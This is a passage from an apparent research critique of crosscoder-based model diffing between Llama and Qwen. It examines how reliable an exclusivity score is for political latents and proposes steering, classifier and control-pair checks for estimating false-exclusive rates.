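| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Danish | 42% | 25% | 65% | 14% |
| Finnish | 40% | 6% | 17% | 1% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Slovenian | 28% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| Slovak | 19% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Bulgarian | 31% | 1% | 24% | 0% |
| Estonian | 28% | 1% | 36% | 0% |

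Both models have a usable direction for every language in the table. Yet 13 of the 22 translations failed, if we count as failures those that worked on less than 10 percent of prompts. Languages that are common in web text, such as German and Spanish, generally transferred better than rare ones. An auditor who relied on this test would have called Estonian exclusive to whichever model, 2B or 9B, the starting vector came from.

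If the exclusivity score missed shared concepts at the same rate of 59 percent, a score of 5 would multiply the odds that a latent is a real exclusive by at most 1.7. For example, it would raise a 1 percent chance to at most about 1.7 percent. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used one steering strength per vector, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken tried ten positive strengths, which might make some failed translations work. But Llama and Qwen differ far more than two Gemma models do, which might make more translations fail.

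Chat models may add another difficulty. Chen and colleagues got weaker transfer when they stitched the chat versions of the two Gemma models and translated vectors for following formatting instructions. They suspect this is because their maps were never trained on template tokens.

The score may also contain an avoidable error. A map of the form $Wh + b$ should translate a decoder vector using $W$ alone, as Chen and colleagues do for steering vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken's published formula also adds $b$. If their code follows the formula, every translated latent steers the other model in the same extra direction, whatever the latent represents.

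The worked examples fit this possibility. In three of the five, Qwen drifts into repetitive text about "the user", although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. But Qwen might produce such text under any heavy steering. The offset also can't dominate every translation, since many of the standard crosscoder's latents had the same effect in both models. Steering Qwen with $b$ alone, and with a random vector of the same length, would show how much the offset matters.

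### When steering fails for other reasons

Even a correct translation may not change what the other model writes. In the same language experiment, Gemma 2 9B's own French vector, computed from its activations, produced French on only 9 percent of prompts, while the vector translated from the 2B model produced it on 69 percent. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese showed similar gaps. The 9B model could evidently be steered into all four languages, even though its own vectors mostly failed to do so. The failure of a single vector is therefore poor evidence that a model can't be steered toward a concept.

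Another problem is that most of the steering strengths, which range from 0 to 10, are far above the latent's normal activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken define a strength of 1 as the latent's highest activation on the training text. In their worked examples, both models still answer more or less normally at strength 3, and the differences between them mostly appear at 5 and 7, where the text is often becoming incoherent.

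Claude is then comparing broken text, so its ratings can be too high or too low. For the latent about legal language, it gave the highest similarity rating because both models kept using the word "problem", although Qwen's output was close to gibberish by then. An occasional score of 1 may also be wrong.

Even a perfect linear test would miss a counterpart that has no single fixed direction, or one at a layer the test doesn't cover. The score also only weakly supports Jiralerspong and Bricken's narrower claim that the other model has no direct linear counterpart to the latent, because the score shows only that one affine map between one layer of each model failed to produce the same effect.

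### Steering both models on 30 prompts

The team also ran a more targeted test on the main political latents. They wrote 30 prompts for each latent, such as questions about Tiananmen Square for the Communist Party latent, and steered both models while they answered. Claude rated each answer from 1 to 5 for alignment with Communist Party positions or with American exceptionalism, and the team converted these ratings to percentages.

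Steering with the Communist Party latent moved Qwen's ratings up and down but had almost no effect on Llama's. Steering with the American exceptionalism latent raised Llama's ratings and left Qwen's at 20 percent, the lowest value on the converted scale. The team found similar contrasts for the main latents in its comparison of GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model.

These prompts suit the task better than "Tell me something" because they raise the relevant subject and give a weak tendency more chance to show. But the paper doesn't specify which vector the team added to the other model. The DFC's own vector for that model is zero, so adding it would have no effect on any model. If the team used the translated vector instead, the test has the same weaknesses as the exclusivity score and doesn't independently confirm it.

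The team also steered the two models on questions about other countries. Qwen still brought up the Communist Party, and Llama described the United States when asked about Italy. This shows that the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general, but it gives no evidence about whether the other model represents the same thing.

For a stronger test, an auditor could compute a vector from the other model's own activations. For example, they could collect text that defends the Chinese government's positions and text on the same subjects that doesn't, then subtract Llama's average activations on the second set from its average activations on the first. If adding this vector makes Llama defend those positions, Llama has a usable direction for the behaviour, even if no map produced it. This would take only modest extra work, since Jiralerspong and Bricken had already computed vectors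 for other behaviours in Llama without using a crosscoder.

### Looking for the same tokens

An auditor can also check an exclusive latent without steering, by searching the other model for latents that fire on the same tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken tried an informal version of this by looking for counterparts among the latents reserved for the other model. But they relied on the latents' descriptions, which can differ even when the latents respond to the same text.

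Chen and colleagues compared latents on actual tokens, within model families. They multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the model's score for the token that came next, then measured how closely this product correlated with the product for the translated latent in the other model. A high correlation means that the two latents fire on the same tokens and affect the prediction in the same way. Comparing effects on the prediction is useful for political latents, because two latents could fire on the same article about China but make different continuations more likely. Applying this measure to Llama and Qwen would also require matching the next tokens, since the two models split text differently.

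Another approach is to train a simple classifier on model B's activations to predict when A's latent fires. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that this would catch concepts that a translation misses. When they moved classifiers from a small Pythia model to a larger one, accuracy was poor on tasks involving code and language identification, but retraining the classifiers on the same translated latents restored it, so the larger model did have the information.

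The classifier, like a freely fitted direction, could succeed by detecting a related concept, such as Chinese politics in the case of Qwen's Communist Party latent. The auditor should therefore compare texts on the same political subjects that do and don't activate the latent. If the classifier can still tell such texts apart when they are new, Llama probably represents something close to the latent's concept.

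### Training a separate dictionary

The crosscoder may have missed the concept in model B, in which case none of its latents for B will match the exclusive latent. The auditor can search for the concept again in a dictionary trained on B alone. A match would be good evidence of a false exclusive, but finding no match would be weak evidence that the latent is exclusive, because large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained on the same model with different seeds shared only 30 percent of their latents.

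If B has the concept and each new dictionary has an independent 30 percent chance of containing a matching latent, five dictionaries would all miss it 17 percent of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, because some concepts are harder to find than others, so all five could miss a difficult concept much more often.

A technique from Chen and colleagues could improve the odds. They translated a dictionary from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, then trained it further. It needed 30 to 50 percent less computation than a dictionary trained from scratch to explain about 90 percent of the variance, and its latents stayed closer to their starting directions.

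The team did this to save computation, but an auditor could use the same method to start B's dictionary from A's exclusive latents. Latents that survive training and still fire on the same tokens would be likely false exclusives. The map would still translate rare concepts badly at first, but training on B's activations could correct some of these errors.

### Comparing two training runs of one architecture

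All these checks need a known error rate, and the most direct way to measure one is to compare two models that ought to have the same concepts. Identical copies of one model are too easy a test because they also share coordinates. Two models with the same architecture and training text but different random starting weights would be a better control, because they should have learned mostly the same things even though their activation spaces share no coordinates.

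An auditor would train a DFC on this control pair, apply the same filters and count the reserved latents that score 5. Nearly all of these should be false exclusives. If 60 percent of the control pair's latents scored 5, compared with 70 percent for Llama and Qwen, separate training alone would be enough to explain most of the high scores between Llama and Qwen. Their rate of false exclusives could be even higher than the control pair suggests, because the control models would share a tokenizer and be easier to translate between.

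Jiralerspong and Bricken report no such control. The two Gemma models come closer to providing one because they belong to the same family, but they differ in size, and the language experiment tested only vectors chosen in advance. Retraining the crosscoder with new seeds can't replace the control, because it doesn't remove errors that the training loss favours.

A second control would measure how often the procedure detects a real difference. The auditor could train one of the two matched models further to have a known behaviour, then compare it with the other. *Delta-Crosscoder* used implanted behaviours in this way, but only between a model and its own fine-tune. If 90 percent of latents for implanted behaviours scored 5, and 60 percent of latents from the unmodified pair did too, a score of 5 would multiply the odds of a real difference by only 1.5. If only 5 percent of latents from the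 unmodified pair scored 5, the factor would be 18, which would make the score a useful test.
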